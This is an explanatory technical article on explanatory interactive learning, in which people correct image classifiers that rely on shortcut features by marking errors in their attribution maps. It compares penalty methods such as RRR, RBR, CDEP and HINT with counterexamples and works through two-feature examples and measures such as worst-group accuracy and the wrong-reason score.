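# Revising Machine Learning Models by Correcting Their Explanations: How Reliably It Works

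## Correcting a model through its explanations

Explanatory interactive learning (XIL) is a way of training machine learning models in which a person corrects both a model's predictions and the reasons behind them. An algorithm shows which parts of an input the model used to make a prediction, the person marks any errors in this explanation, and further training uses those corrections. XIL is meant mainly for models that give right answers on the available data for reasons that will not hold elsewhere.

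In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) demonstrated the problem by adding a grey square of 4 by 4 pixels to a random corner of each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels. In the training images, a digit y had a square of shade 255 − 25y, so every 3 had a square of shade 180 and every 7 a square of shade 80. In the test images, the shade was random. A small neural network with two hidden layers reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images but only 55% on the test images. A network of the same design, trained and tested on the same digits without squares, reached 98% in training and 96% in testing. The first network had relied on the squares, and in one image it classified a 7 as a 3 because of the square in the corner.

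Suppose someone wants to repair this network but can supply only labels. The network already classifies 996 out of 1,000 training images correctly. Adding the label "7" to an image it already classifies as a 7 changes very little in training, and the label fits the rule "go by the square" as well as it fits "go by the shape". Labelled images with random squares would separate the two rules, but a person would need to know that the square matters before collecting them.

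Ross and colleagues also built a dataset of 5-by-5-pixel colour images in which two rules fit every label. In every image of one class, the four corner pixels share a colour and the three pixels at the top middle all differ; in the other class, neither is true. Trained on the labels alone, the network learned the corner rule in every run. When the researchers penalised it for being sensitive to the corners, it learned the other rule.

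The grey square is a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the word for decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. In the narrower sense that suits XIL, a shortcut is the feature such a rule uses, which predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. Some papers call it a confounder or a spurious feature. Shortcuts also arise without anyone planting them. Ross and colleagues cite a model for prioritizing pneumonia patients that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. Patients with asthma had received better care, and the hospital records reflected that care as well as the disease.

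### Explainers and attribution maps

An explainer is an algorithm that produces an explanation of a model's prediction. Most explainers in XIL return an attribution map, which scores each part of the input by how much it influenced the prediction. When the map is laid over an image, high scores appear as bright regions. For the network above, one would expect a bright corner. Four explainers are common in this literature.

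Input gradients are the derivatives of the model's output with respect to each input value. A large derivative at a pixel means a slight change to that pixel would change the output.

GradCAM works on convolutional networks, image models whose layers produce grids of detected features. It weights each grid in a late layer by how strongly the predicted class's score responds to it, then adds the weighted grids together. It stretches the resulting coarse map to the size of the image, so the map can highlight regions but not single pixels.

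LIME does not need access to the model's internals. It makes many copies of the input with some words or image patches missing, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple model, usually linear, to the results. The simple model's weights are the explanation.

Influence functions estimate how altering or removing a training example would change a model, without retraining it. In *Right for Better Reasons*, Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021) used them to build an attribution map. They estimated how much changing each pixel of a training image would shift the model's parameters, then multiplied that estimate by the input gradient.

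On the digit images, Ross and colleagues measured about 1.5 seconds per explanation for LIME on a laptop and less than a ten-thousandth of a second for input gradients. LIME is therefore hardly practical for a method that recomputes explanations at every training step. It also depends on random sampling, which can make its explanations of the model imprecise, as *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) points out.

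### The four-step loop

Research groups developed the various XIL methods separately and with somewhat different aims. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) showed that the methods fit a single loop of four steps, called select, explain, obtain and revise. The loop starts with a model already trained in the ordinary way on some annotated examples, and a pool of other examples that lack a label, an explanation or both. For example, a labeled image of a 7 can be in the pool if nobody has marked which parts of it matter.

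In one round of the digits example, the system selects an image of a 7 from the pool. The network predicts 7, and the explainer produces a map that highlights a corner of the image. The person confirms the label and marks the corner as irrelevant. The system then adds the image and its correction to the annotated set and resumes training on the enlarged set. The loop repeats until the budget of rounds runs out or the model is good enough. The designer of a method has choices to make at every step.

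The cases to explain can be selected manually, at random or strategically. One obvious strategy is to borrow from active learning, an older technique in which a person labels the examples the model is least certain about. This is a poor way to find shortcuts, because a network that relies on the square will tend to be confident where the square gives the right answer. Some systems let the person choose the cases. In 2022 Teso and colleagues knew of no research on how to select the cases where correcting the explanation would improve the model most. They also warned that a set of individually accurate explanations can lead the user to overrate the model if the set misses part of its behaviour.

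The choice of explainer depends partly on the model. LIME works with any classifier, input gradients need a differentiable one, and GradCAM in its usual form needs a convolutional network. The choice also determines what the person sees. Friedrich and colleagues show an image for which the GradCAM map of an uncorrected digit classifier did not highlight the corner containing the shortcut, although the network's test accuracy showed that it relied on that shortcut. Anyone looking at that map would have found nothing to correct. An explanation that misrepresents the model may also show a flaw the model does not have, and Teso and colleagues note that asking people to correct it wastes their effort.

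Feedback usually takes the form of a feedback mask, a map the same size as the input that marks which parts the model should or should not use. Friedrich and colleagues observe that people generally find it easier to name a wrong reason than a right one, partly because the irrelevant part of an image tends to be much larger than the relevant part. But a model corrected by marking the wrong reason may replace one bad reason with another. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025), participants instead confirmed or moved a box that supposedly showed where a classifier had found a face. Some systems also accept rules in words, such as an instruction never to use an object's shape.

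In much of the research, no person gives the feedback. Researchers who add a grey square to an image know where it is, so a program can generate the mask. In their standard experiments, Friedrich and colleagues supplied a correct mask for every training image, which is much more help than a real user would give.

Methods also differ in how the feedback enters training. Penalty methods penalise attribution on parts marked as irrelevant, and reward methods encourage it on parts marked as relevant. Both add a term to the quantity that training minimises. Another approach leaves that quantity unchanged and adds counterexamples, which are copies of a training input with the same label but with the part marked as irrelevant changed. For the digits, these would be further copies of the 7 with squares of random shades. Correction can start with training or come after the model has learned the shortcut,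 and the model may update after every case or, as Pesenti and colleagues describe, only after a whole debugging session.

### Where the framework came from

The idea of letting users correct a model through its explanations predates its use in deep learning. Teso and colleagues trace it to explanatory debugging, particularly EluciDebug, a system that sorted email with a simple word-based classifier. EluciDebug showed users the words behind each decision and their weights, which users could raise or lower directly. In a deep network, no single weight represents a word or part of an image, so users have to correct the model less directly.

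In 2017, Ross and colleagues introduced a penalty on input gradients wherever an annotation marked the input as irrelevant. The method is now known as RRR, after the paper's title, "Right for the Right Reasons". They argued that if explanations faithfully describe what a model does, then forcing the explanations to agree with expert knowledge should bring the model's behaviour closer to that knowledge. Much of the later dispute about explanatory interactive learning (XIL) is over whether explanations are faithful in this way. Ross and colleagues fixed their annotations before training began and left involving a person in the process to future work.

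Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, added the interaction and gave the framework (XIL) its name. They extended active learning by showing the person the model's prediction and explanation with each example, and they distinguished three outcomes. If both are right, the person does nothing. If the prediction is wrong, the person gives the correct label, as in ordinary active learning. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the person corrects the explanation. This last case had no counterpart in active learning, and Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Right for the Right Scientific Reasons*, call it the main target of XIL. The basic idea has changed little since. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (2026) still describes XIL as correcting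 labels and giving feedback on explanations, and treats how well it can detect and reduce bias as an open question.

### What it means to revise a model

A claim that feedback revised a model may mean that the model's answers improved where the shortcut fails, that its explanations changed, that it stopped depending on the shortcut, or that the change also holds for new inputs and other explainers. A method can achieve one of these without the others, so its evidence has to be judged against all four.

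It is easiest to check whether a model's answers have improved when the shortcut is known, because researchers can measure accuracy on test data in which the shortcut is absent or no longer predicts the label. Ross and colleagues succeeded with the digits by this standard, since the penalised network did as well on images with random squares as a network of the same design did on plain MNIST. When the shortcut is unknown, the check can fail badly, because using the shortcut raises accuracy on a test set that contains it too.

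A change in a model's explanations is weaker evidence of a successful correction than a change in its behaviour, especially when training has acted on the explanations directly. Friedrich and colleagues tried six methods on photographs of skin lesions, some of which had coloured patches beside the lesion that served as a shortcut. No method raised accuracy on test images without the patches, yet most of the attribution maps showed less activity on the patches than before. Friedrich and colleagues count this as an improvement in the explanations, but the same result would appear if training had changed the maps without changing the model's behaviour.

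This could happen with the grey squares. Each of the ten digits has its own shade, and the shades are spaced 25 apart. A network's output could stay constant for shades near each of these ten values and jump in between. The input gradient at the square would then be zero on every training image, and the corner of the map would be dark, even though the network still used the shade to tell the digits apart.

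Testing whether a model depends on a shortcut requires changing the input and observing its answers. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) did this with two image classifiers, a convolutional network and a transformer, by showing them either the object alone or the shortcut alone. Training that forced attribution maps onto the object mainly improved the maps. Training on images with everything but the object removed did more to reduce dependence on the shortcut, provided that the shortcut occupied a separate part of the image. Reducing dependence on one shortcut may not improve accuracy, because the model may have started relying on another.

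Correcting a network's explanations on particular images with one explainer may not change how it behaves on new images, or what a different explainer shows. A penalty on input gradients constrains the network only at the images where training applies it. Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, examined small convolutional networks after correction through input gradients. The networks classified digits with random squares almost perfectly, and their input gradients no longer highlighted the square, but GradCAM and LIME still highlighted part of it.

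## How the correction enters the model

A feedback mask has no effect until training uses it to change the model's parameters. Five of the six methods that Friedrich and colleagues compared do this through the loss, the quantity that training minimises. They all minimise a sum of this form:

prediction loss + λ × explanation loss

The prediction loss measures how far the model's answers are from the labels, and the explanation loss measures how far its explanations are from the person's feedback. Before training, the developer sets the number λ (lambda), which determines how heavily errors in the explanation count compared with errors in the answer. The sixth method, counterexamples, changes the training data instead.

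### A worked example with two features

A model small enough to solve by hand shows what each kind of correction does. The label y is either +1 or −1. The input has a true feature x₁ and a shortcut x₂, and both equal y in every training example. The model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the sign of the output is the predicted label. The prediction loss is the squared difference between the output and y.

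On the training data the output is (w₁ + w₂)y, so any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. Training that starts with both weights at zero ends at (0.5, 0.5), because the two features are identical and their weights always receive the same update. If the shortcut then flips, so that x₂ = −y, the output is 0.5y − 0.5y = 0, which gives no information about y. The weights (1, 0) also fit the training data perfectly, and their output is still y after the flip.

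Suppose a person marks x₂ as irrelevant and the explanation loss is w₂². Training now minimises (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + λw₂². Neither term can be negative, and both are zero only at (w₁, w₂) = (1, 0), so training reaches that point for any positive λ if it runs long enough. The model then no longer uses the shortcut x₂ and fits the training data as well as before.

The penalty worsens the fit to the training labels when the shortcut predicts them better than the true feature does. Suppose x₁ equals y in only 90% of the training examples, while x₂ still equals y in all of them. Without a correction, the best weights (w₁, w₂) are (0, 1). With the penalty, they are w₂ = 0.36/(0.36 + λ) and w₁ = 0.8(1 − w₂). At λ = 0.36 the weights are (0.4, 0.5), and the model still follows the shortcut whenever the two features disagree. At λ = 3.24 they are (0.72, 0.1), so the model follows the true feature instead,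 and training accuracy falls from 100% to 90%. A larger λ therefore reduces reliance on the marked feature and worsens the fit to the training labels, whether or not the person marked the right feature.

Finding a good λ is harder in a real network. Ross and colleagues advise setting it so that the two parts of the loss have similar orders of magnitude. That value depends on the explainer, because explainers produce scores on very different scales. On the digits with grey squares, Friedrich and colleagues used a λ of 1 for one penalty method and 1,000,000 for another. Even for a single method, the values do not carry over between experiments. For the penalty on influence functions, Shao and colleagues used 0.001 on these digits, while Friedrich and colleagues used 100,000 on the same digits with a different network.

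Friedrich and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 1,000,000 and kept those with the best test accuracy. The shades of the squares were random in the test images, so this search favored values that removed the shortcut. They acknowledge the difficulty that someone who does not yet know the shortcut has no such test set.

### Four penalties

RRR penalises input gradients. For one training example with input values xᵢ, predicted class probabilities pₖ and mask values mᵢ, its explanation loss is

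Σᵢ (mᵢ · ∂/∂xᵢ Σₖ log pₖ)²

The mask value is 1 where the input should be irrelevant and 0 elsewhere. Everything after mᵢ is the gradient of the log class probabilities with respect to the input. In the worked example, the gradient of the output with respect to x₂ is w₂, so the penalty is the w₂² used above. This gradient is the same at every input only because the model is linear.

Ross and colleagues took logarithms because this worked best in practice. They considered rewarding large gradients in relevant places but decided against it, because the gradient of a relevant input should often be small when an example lies far from the boundary between classes, and nobody knows in advance how large it should be. They preferred a penalty to deleting the marked inputs because a person's mask may be imprecise.

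An example without a mask adds nothing to the explanation loss, so people need to annotate only part of the data. On the small colour images, Ross and colleagues needed masks for about 1,000 images to switch the network from the corner rule to the other one. When they put some annotated images in every training batch, 50 were enough.

They also devised a version for when nobody can supply a mask. A program trains one network and marks the inputs with the largest gradients in each image. It then trains a second network with a penalty on those inputs, and repeats the process until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing. An expert can compare the resulting networks and choose the one with the most sensible explanations. On the colour images, the second network learned the other rule without human help.

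Because RRR's loss already contains a derivative, training has to compute derivatives of derivatives.

RRR-G, which comes from *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, keeps the squared penalty but replaces the input gradient with a normalised GradCAM map:

Σᵢ (mᵢ · GradCAMᵢ)²

Because the map is normalised, the penalty depends on how bright the marked region is compared with the rest of the map. GradCAM also keeps only positive influences, so a marked region that lowers the score of the class being explained adds nothing to the penalty.

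RBR (Right for Better Reasons) puts the map based on influence functions in the same place:

Σᵢ (mᵢ · IFᵢ · IGᵢ)²

IGᵢ is the input gradient, and IFᵢ is the estimated effect of input value i on the model's parameters. A full influence function also accounts for the curvature of the loss, using the inverse of a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter. Shao and colleagues replaced that matrix with the identity matrix, which removes the most computationally demanding step. The simplified function still contains a second derivative, which training has to differentiate again.

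In the worked example, the RBR penalty is 16w₂⁴ for any weights that fit the training data. It too is zero only at w₂ = 0, so it leads to (1, 0). But a fourth power is steep when w₂ is large and almost flat when w₂ is small. At w₂ = 0.5 the penalty is 1, four times RRR's penalty, while at w₂ = 0.1 it is 0.0016, less than a sixth of RRR's. This suggests why the method is hard to tune. Friedrich and colleagues found that RBR's explanation loss was so small by default that it needed a very high λ, which made training unstable. They had to cap the explanation loss to stop the gradients from exploding.

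Shao and colleagues allow three mask values in RBR: 1 for a feature the model should avoid, 0 for no opinion and −1 for a feature it should favour. However, their printed formula squares the mask value, so −1 discourages use of the feature just as 1 does. Their experiment on the colour images used only 0 and 1.

CDEP (contextual decomposition explanation penalization) does without input gradients. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, built it on contextual decomposition, an explainer that follows a chosen group of inputs through the network layer by layer. At each layer it splits the result into a part β that comes from the group and a part γ that holds everything else. At the last layer β + γ equals the network's output before conversion to probabilities. The person names the group S and a target for its importance, and the explanation loss is the absolute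 difference between the two:

Σ |β(S) − target|

The target for a shortcut is zero. In the worked example, β is w₂x₂ and γ is w₁x₁, so the loss is |w₂| and the result is again (1, 0). Friedrich and colleagues print a version of this formula with the feedback mask in place of the target. Their mask is 1 on the shortcut, so applying the formula literally would raise the shortcut's importance. The mask symbol in their formula must therefore stand for the target.

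Because CDEP takes feedback on groups of inputs, it can express corrections that a mask over single pixels cannot. For digits whose colour gave away the label, Rieger and colleagues set the importance of each individual pixel to zero. The network could then use only combinations of pixels, which carry the shape. For photographs of skin lesions, they wrote a program that found the coloured patches by how much they differed from skin tones, so nobody had to draw the masks by hand.

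### Rewarding the right region

HINT (Human Importance-aware Network Tuning) uses feedback about which parts of the input the model should rely on. Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) developed it in *Taking a HINT* for models that answer questions about images or write captions for them. Such a model may answer "yellow" when asked the colour of some bananas, regardless of how ripe they are, because that answer was common in training. For the question-answering model, the feedback came from people who sharpened regions of a blurred image until they could answer the question. Records of the regions they sharpened were available for about 6% of the training data.

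The method gives every region of an image two scores. The human score compares people's attention inside the region with their attention outside it. The network's score is the gradient of the correct answer's score with respect to the features of that region. Human scores lie between 0 and 1 while the network's have no fixed range, so Selvaraju and colleagues compare only the order of the regions. They find every pair that the network ranks the opposite way from people and add up the differences between the network's scores for the two regions, a and b:

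Σ |score(a) − score(b)| over misranked pairs + λ × prediction loss

In this formula λ multiplies the prediction loss, so a larger value weakens the correction, the reverse of its effect in the general formula.

Selvaraju and colleagues also tried the more direct method of training the model's attention weights to match the human maps. This did little to reduce the model's reliance on common answers, because the layers after the attention step can produce an answer without using the image content they receive. Gradients of the answer, by contrast, also depend on those later layers.

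The worked example shows that a reward can leave the model relying on the shortcut. Suppose the feedback is that x₁ matters, and the explanation loss is zero whenever w₁ is at least 0.5. The uncorrected model has w₁ = 0.5, so the loss is already zero and training changes nothing. The output still drops to 0 when the shortcut flips. HINT's ranking loss has the same limitation. If x₁ should rank above x₂, a model with weights (0.3, 0.7) has a loss of 0.4, and training shifts weight to x₁ only until the two weights are equal and the loss is zero. A reward that required w₁ to be at least 1 would bring the model to (1, 0), but setting that threshold requires knowing the right weight beforehand. This difficulty led Ross and colleagues to choose a penalty.

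The benchmark by Friedrich and colleagues uses a different formula under the name HINT. It takes the average over training examples of

Σᵢ (GradCAMᵢ − mᵢ)²

where the map is normalised and mᵢ is now 1 on the relevant region and 0 everywhere else. Outside the relevant region this reduces to the square of the attribution, which is a penalty on everything the person did not mark, shortcut included. Applied to the weights of the worked example, it becomes (w₁ − 1)² + w₂² and leads to (1, 0). Friedrich and colleagues nonetheless class HINT as a reward method and write that it is not explicitly trained to avoid shortcuts. Going by the printed formula, their results for HINT describe a mixture of reward and penalty, and they cannot settle how well the original ranking loss would do.

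### Counterexamples

Teso and Kersting introduced counterexamples in an algorithm called CAIPI, which appears as CE in the benchmark. For each component that the person marks as irrelevant, the program makes a fixed number of altered copies of the example. It replaces the component's value with a random value, a chosen alternative, or the value from another training example of the same class.

In the worked example, copies with a random x₂ have an average loss of (w₁ − 1)² + w₂², which is zero only at (1, 0). That solution also fits the original data. Setting x₂ to the opposite of the label works too, because a perfect fit then requires both w₁ + w₂ = 1 and w₁ − w₂ = 1. Borrowing x₂ from another example of the same class leaves every copy identical to its original, because x₂ is the same throughout each class. This third method can help only where the shortcut varies within a class. The grey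 squares within a class have the same shade but vary in position. Another image of a 7 has its square in a different corner three times out of four, so the borrowed corner would usually be plain background.

Teso and Kersting justify the method with a similar argument about linear classifiers that separate two classes by the widest possible margin. If two copies differ only in the irrelevant feature and both lie exactly on the edge of the margin, the classifier must give both the same output, which is possible only if that feature's weight is zero. Adding the copies therefore approximates constraining the weight directly.

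The number of copies works much like λ. If x₁ is right in only 90% of the examples, one random copy per original gives weights of about (0.71, 0.21), and five copies give about (0.79, 0.06). The shortcut still predicts the label in the originals, which stay in the dataset, so a few copies reduce its predictive value without eliminating it.

CAIPI uses the explanation only to show the person what to correct. Training doesn't involve computing explanations, so the method works with any explainer and with models that have no gradients, such as random forests, which combine many decision trees. However, someone must set sensible rules for altering inputs. Filling a corner of an image with random grey is easy, but a random blood pressure may contradict the rest of a patient's record. Gradient penalties need no such rules, which Ross and colleagues count as an advantage.

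Altered copies can also move a model in an unhelpful direction. Slany (2025), in *Enhancing Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, analysed this mathematically for random forests. The copies made the forest's decision boundary more likely to shift, but a shift did not necessarily improve its predictions. In a simulation, a filter could distinguish helpful copies from unhelpful ones by checking whether the original input was typical of the dataset. It prevented outliers from being copied. Slany also used generative models to produce more plausible copies of images and tabular data. He describes another problem, catastrophic feedback forgetting, in which the person's annotations carry too little weight in the training data to affect the final model's predictions.

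### Where the methods differ

The table lists the main choices behind each method. Friedrich and colleagues measured the times for 50 passes over the digits with a small convolutional network. Training without correction took 96 seconds.

| Method | Explainer used in training | What the person marks | What changes | Suitable models | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | Input gradients | Irrelevant parts | Loss (penalty) | Differentiable | 492 |
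| RRR-G | GradCAM | Irrelevant parts | Loss (penalty) | Convolutional networks | 291 |
| RBR | Influence functions and input gradients | Irrelevant parts | Loss (penalty) | Differentiable | 1,009 |
| CDEP | Contextual decomposition | Groups of inputs, with a target importance | Loss (penalty) | Neural networks | 451 |
| HINT, benchmark version | GradCAM | Relevant parts | Loss (reward, with a penalty elsewhere) | Convolutional networks | 286 |
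| CE (CAIPI) | None | Irrelevant parts | Training data | Any | 178 |

A correction can enter through the loss or through the training data, and the two can fail in different ways. A term in the loss acts on one explainer's output, which training can change without changing the model's answers. A counterexample in the data acts on the answers directly, but only for the alterations that someone thought to make. A mask drawn with one explainer can be used with another. For example, a person can draw a mask while looking at a LIME map, and a developer can then use it in a penalty on input gradients.

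In principle, the penalty methods can also use other explainers. RRR-G and RBR are RRR with a different explainer, and Rieger and colleagues note that their own loss, CDEP, would work with any differentiable one. The obstacle is mostly the computing resources required, and published accounts of these differ. Rieger and colleagues argue that contextual decomposition needs far fewer resources than gradient penalties because it takes only an ordinary forward and backward pass and a small, constant amount of extra memory, whereas even the simplest gradient penalty more than doubles the memory required. Friedrich and colleagues found CDEP only slightly faster than RRR and report that it needed the most graphics memory of the six methods. Part of the difference may come from how much of the network each group trained. On the skin photographs, Rieger and colleagues froze the early layers of a large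 network and trained only the last ones, which lets CDEP skip the gradients of the frozen layers.

Estimates of RBR's training time also differ. Shao and colleagues report 9 minutes for RBR and 7 for RRR on the digits, using a network with hidden layers of 10 and 5 units. In the benchmark's larger network, RBR took about twice as long as RRR and more than ten times as long as uncorrected training. The two methods that use only GradCAM were the fastest of those that change the loss, which makes them the most practical candidates for very deep image models. Training with counterexamples was faster still, since one altered copy per image only doubles the amount of data.

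### Variants from 2025 and 2026

The methods described so far use a fixed mask and apply it evenly. Recent work has changed when a penalty applies, where the mask comes from, and when in training a person gives feedback.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, penalise only the regions that most support a prediction. They divide an image into 50 regions and search for a small set that keeps the model confident when it sees only those regions and makes it lose confidence when they are missing. The search selects up to ten regions, in order of importance. If the first lies outside the area that a person marked as relevant, a deviation loss lowers the model's confidence on that region alone and raises its confidence on the rest of the image. A redundancy loss penalises any confidence added by later regions outside the area. Both losses apply only to correct predictions made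 with more than 75% confidence and, for image classifiers, only at every tenth training step. Since both use the model's outputs on partly hidden images, the method falls somewhere between an attribution penalty and counterexamples.

This selectivity has a drawback in the two-feature example, if hiding a feature means setting it to zero. The deviation loss stops as soon as w₁ exceeds w₂, just past (0.5, 0.5), which leaves the weights nearly equal. The redundancy loss does not widen the gap, because Chen and colleagues hold the score of the earlier regions fixed when they compute its gradient, and with only two features that gradient lowers both weights equally. In an image with 50 regions, the two losses have more features to act on. Chen and colleagues applied the method to image classifiers and, in a small trial, to a multimodal language model that operates a phone by tapping on its screen.

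ALIGN removes the person from the process. In *From Attribution to Action*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) alternate between training an image classifier and training a smaller network, the masker, which produces the mask. The masker learns to select a compact, smooth area that leaves the classifier confident of the correct label when it sees only that area and unsure when it sees only the rest. The classifier learns to predict the label and to match its GradCAM map to the mask. It trains alone for the first 200 steps so that the masker has something reliable to learn from. ALIGN needs no human annotation and avoids the errors of general-purpose segmentation software, which may outline the wrong object. But the masker selects whatever helps the classifier predict the label, which can include a shortcut. In the two-feature example, nothing in these losses favours x₁ over x₂, whereas a person's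 feedback would indicate which one the model should use.

In *Interactive Learning from Explanations with Adaptive Guidance*, Moazen, Lavoie-Cardinal and Durand (2026) still rely on an expert, who looks at the model's explanations during training and places a few points where they highlight something irrelevant. The method estimates the full mask of relevant evidence from these points, and the expert places later points in response to what the model has since learned. Most methods for images instead collect complete masks before training begins, regardless of what the model goes on to learn. In tests with a simulated expert, Moazen and colleagues report that their method matched or exceeded methods that had the true masks, with fewer interactions.

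## How success is measured

Some measures of a correction's success are based on the model's answers, and others on its attribution maps. One measure can improve while another gets worse, so which methods appear to work depends partly on the measure used.

### Accuracy where the shortcut fails

The most common measure is accuracy on a test set where the shortcut no longer helps. The score depends on how the shortcut was changed. A two-class model that relies completely on the shortcut scores about 50% if the shortcut is random in the test images and 0% if it always points to the wrong class. If the shortcut is missing, the score depends on what the model predicts without it.

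*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2021) used a reversed shortcut. The network had to tell images with one cross from images with two. In the training images, a small box in the bottom left or right corner indicated the class, and in the validation images the box was in the opposite corner. An uncorrected network scored 0 on the validation images, where guessing scores 0.5.

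Researchers also need a baseline to interpret a score. When they plant a shortcut in the images, they can train the same network on the same images without it. The gap in score between that network and the uncorrected one is roughly how much a correction could gain. They can't make this comparison with the skin-lesion photographs, because the patches are part of the original images. Good accuracy also shows only that the model performs well without one particular shortcut, since the test images may contain others.

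Plain accuracy is misleading when the classes differ in size. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) used skin photographs with 2,282 cancerous and 19,372 non-cancerous lesions. A model that never diagnosed cancer would be right 89% of the time, so they averaged the accuracies on the two classes, which would give that model 50%.

They also reported worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst. Dividing the images by diagnosis and by whether they contain a patch gives three groups, because none of the cancerous images has a patch. An uncorrected network correctly classified 96.5% of the non-cancerous lesions with a patch, 79.6% of the cancers, and only 55.9% of the non-cancerous lesions without a patch. Average accuracy does not show how poorly the network does on this last group, where reliance on the patch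 would do the most harm.

Worst-group accuracy can rise while accuracy on another group falls. Correction with RRR raised worst-group accuracy from 55.9% to 60.2%, but the network missed more cancers. Accuracy on cancers fell to 63.2%, while accuracy on non-cancerous lesions without a patch rose to 67.1%. (The 60.2% is below both group averages because Heo and colleagues took the accuracy of the lowest group in each of three runs and then averaged the three.) The groups also have to be relevant to the shortcut. For their digit and plant images, the groups were the classes, so the score was the accuracy on the hardest class, which may be low for reasons unrelated to any shortcut.

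Two models with the same worst-group accuracy may depend on the shortcut to different degrees. Heo and colleagues used different methods to train two networks to tolerate changes to the patch, and the networks' worst-group accuracies were 64.4% and 64.2%. They then painted over the patches in the non-cancerous images with an average colour. Accuracy on those images fell by 37 percentage points for one network and 17 for the other. The results varied widely over the three runs, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

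### Testing which part of the image a model uses

Painting over a patch tests what happens when the shortcut disappears. Dembinsky and colleagues went further and showed their models the object and the shortcut separately. Their measure, foreground preference, is a difference between two accuracies:

foreground preference = accuracy on object-only images − accuracy on shortcut-only images

They replaced the rest of each image with the dataset's average colour. In the shortcut-only images, the shortcut always matched the label, so a model relying on it could reach 100% accuracy. Where the background was the shortcut, they also filled in the space left by the object, since its outline could have revealed the label.

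A positive foreground preference means the model is more accurate when shown only the object than when shown only the shortcut. The value can rise even if the model gets worse at recognising objects. For example, if accuracy falls from 60% to 40% on objects alone and from 50% to 10% on shortcuts alone, foreground preference rises from 10 points to 30. Dembinsky and colleagues therefore interpret it together with the two accuracies.

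The two-feature model from the previous section shows another limit. When the true feature x₁ predicted the label in 90% of examples and the shortcut x₂ predicted it in all of them, a strong penalty gave the weights (0.72, 0.1). That model follows the true feature whenever the two disagree. But if x₁ is set to zero, the output is 0.1x₂, which still has the right sign in every example. The model scores 90% on the true feature alone and 100% on the shortcut alone, so its foreground preference is −10 points. Accuracy on shortcut-only images shows whether a model can use the shortcut when the object is absent, but a model that can do so may still never let the shortcut override the object.

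A test can also favour a method whose training images resemble the test images. One method compared by Dembinsky and colleagues trains the model on objects against the average colour, which is also how the object-only test images look. Some of its gain in foreground preference may therefore come from familiarity with such images. Its accuracy on complete images with random shortcuts is not inflated in this way.

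Relative core sensitivity (RCS) uses noise instead of removing parts of the image. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) defined it in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* for photographs with a mask over the object's own features, which they call the core. Core accuracy is the model's accuracy with noise everywhere outside the core, and spurious accuracy is its accuracy with noise on the core. They reason that noise in a region should have no effect if the model does not use what is there. With ā as the average of the two accuracies,

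RCS = (core accuracy − spurious accuracy) / (2 × min(ā, 1 − ā))

The denominator is the largest gap that two accuracies with that average could have. Suppose a model that resists noise well has a core accuracy of 0.95 and a spurious accuracy of 0.85. Their average is 0.9, and since no accuracy can exceed 1, the gap could be at most 0.2. The actual gap is 0.1, so RCS is 0.5. A model with accuracies of 0.6 and 0.4 has twice the gap, but its gap could have been as large as 1, so its RCS is 0.2. Without the division, any model that resists noise would seem insensitive to where the noise falls.

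RCS can distinguish between models that have similar ordinary accuracy. Of the 42 pretrained image classifiers that Singla and colleagues tested in 2022, two had almost the same accuracy on clean images but differed by 9 percentage points in core accuracy.

The measure detects reliance only on features that noise disrupts. Random noise hardly changes the average colour of a large region, so a model that relies on overall colour might lose little accuracy. Conversely, a model that ignores ordinary backgrounds could still react to the noise itself. As with foreground preference, training can also resemble the test. The method that raised RCS most in the same paper, from 0.62 to 0.76, added noise outside the core during training, along with a gradient penalty.

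### Scoring the attribution map

Friedrich and colleagues introduced the wrong-reason score (WR) to put a number on what people had judged by looking at attribution maps. They set negative attributions to zero, rescale each map to run from 0 to 1, and call a pixel active if its value is above a threshold α. They suggest setting α to the average pixel value over all the maps in the test set. The score is

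WR = Σᵢ mᵢ · b(eᵢ) / Σᵢ mᵢ

where mᵢ is 1 on the shortcut and 0 elsewhere, eᵢ is the rescaled attribution, and b(eᵢ) is 1 for an active pixel and 0 for any other. A grey square of 4 by 4 pixels has 16 pixels. If 6 of them exceed the threshold, WR is 6/16, or 37.5%.

The score counts active pixels regardless of how active they are, so this figure does not mean that 37.5% of the decision rests on the square. Suppose the threshold is 0.1, six pixels of the square and 60 pixels of the digit are active, and all other pixels are at zero. If the six pixels have a value of 0.11 and the digit pixels a value of 1, WR is 37.5% and the square holds about 1% of the total attribution. If these values are swapped, the square holds about 48%, but WR is still 37.5%.

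The score also depends heavily on the explainer. For the same uncorrected digit classifiers, Friedrich and colleagues measured an average WR of 23% with input gradients and 60% with LIME. GradCAM's maps are coarse, so attribution from neighbouring areas can spill into a small square. It is therefore best to compare WRs from the same explainer, before and after correction. Even then, if a researcher recalculates the threshold for each model and training makes the maps more diffuse, the average rises, and pixels in the square can become inactive without any change in their own values.

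A WR of 0 does not show that the model uses the right reason, because it may rely on a different shortcut outside the mask. Friedrich and colleagues found a possible shortcut they had not known about, dark image corners, in the maps of a network corrected for the coloured patches in the skin photographs. The explainer may also fail to show a shortcut that the model still uses, as with the earlier network whose output is flat around each of the ten shades. WR also discards negative attributions, so it misses a shortcut that works only by lowering the score of the class being explained.

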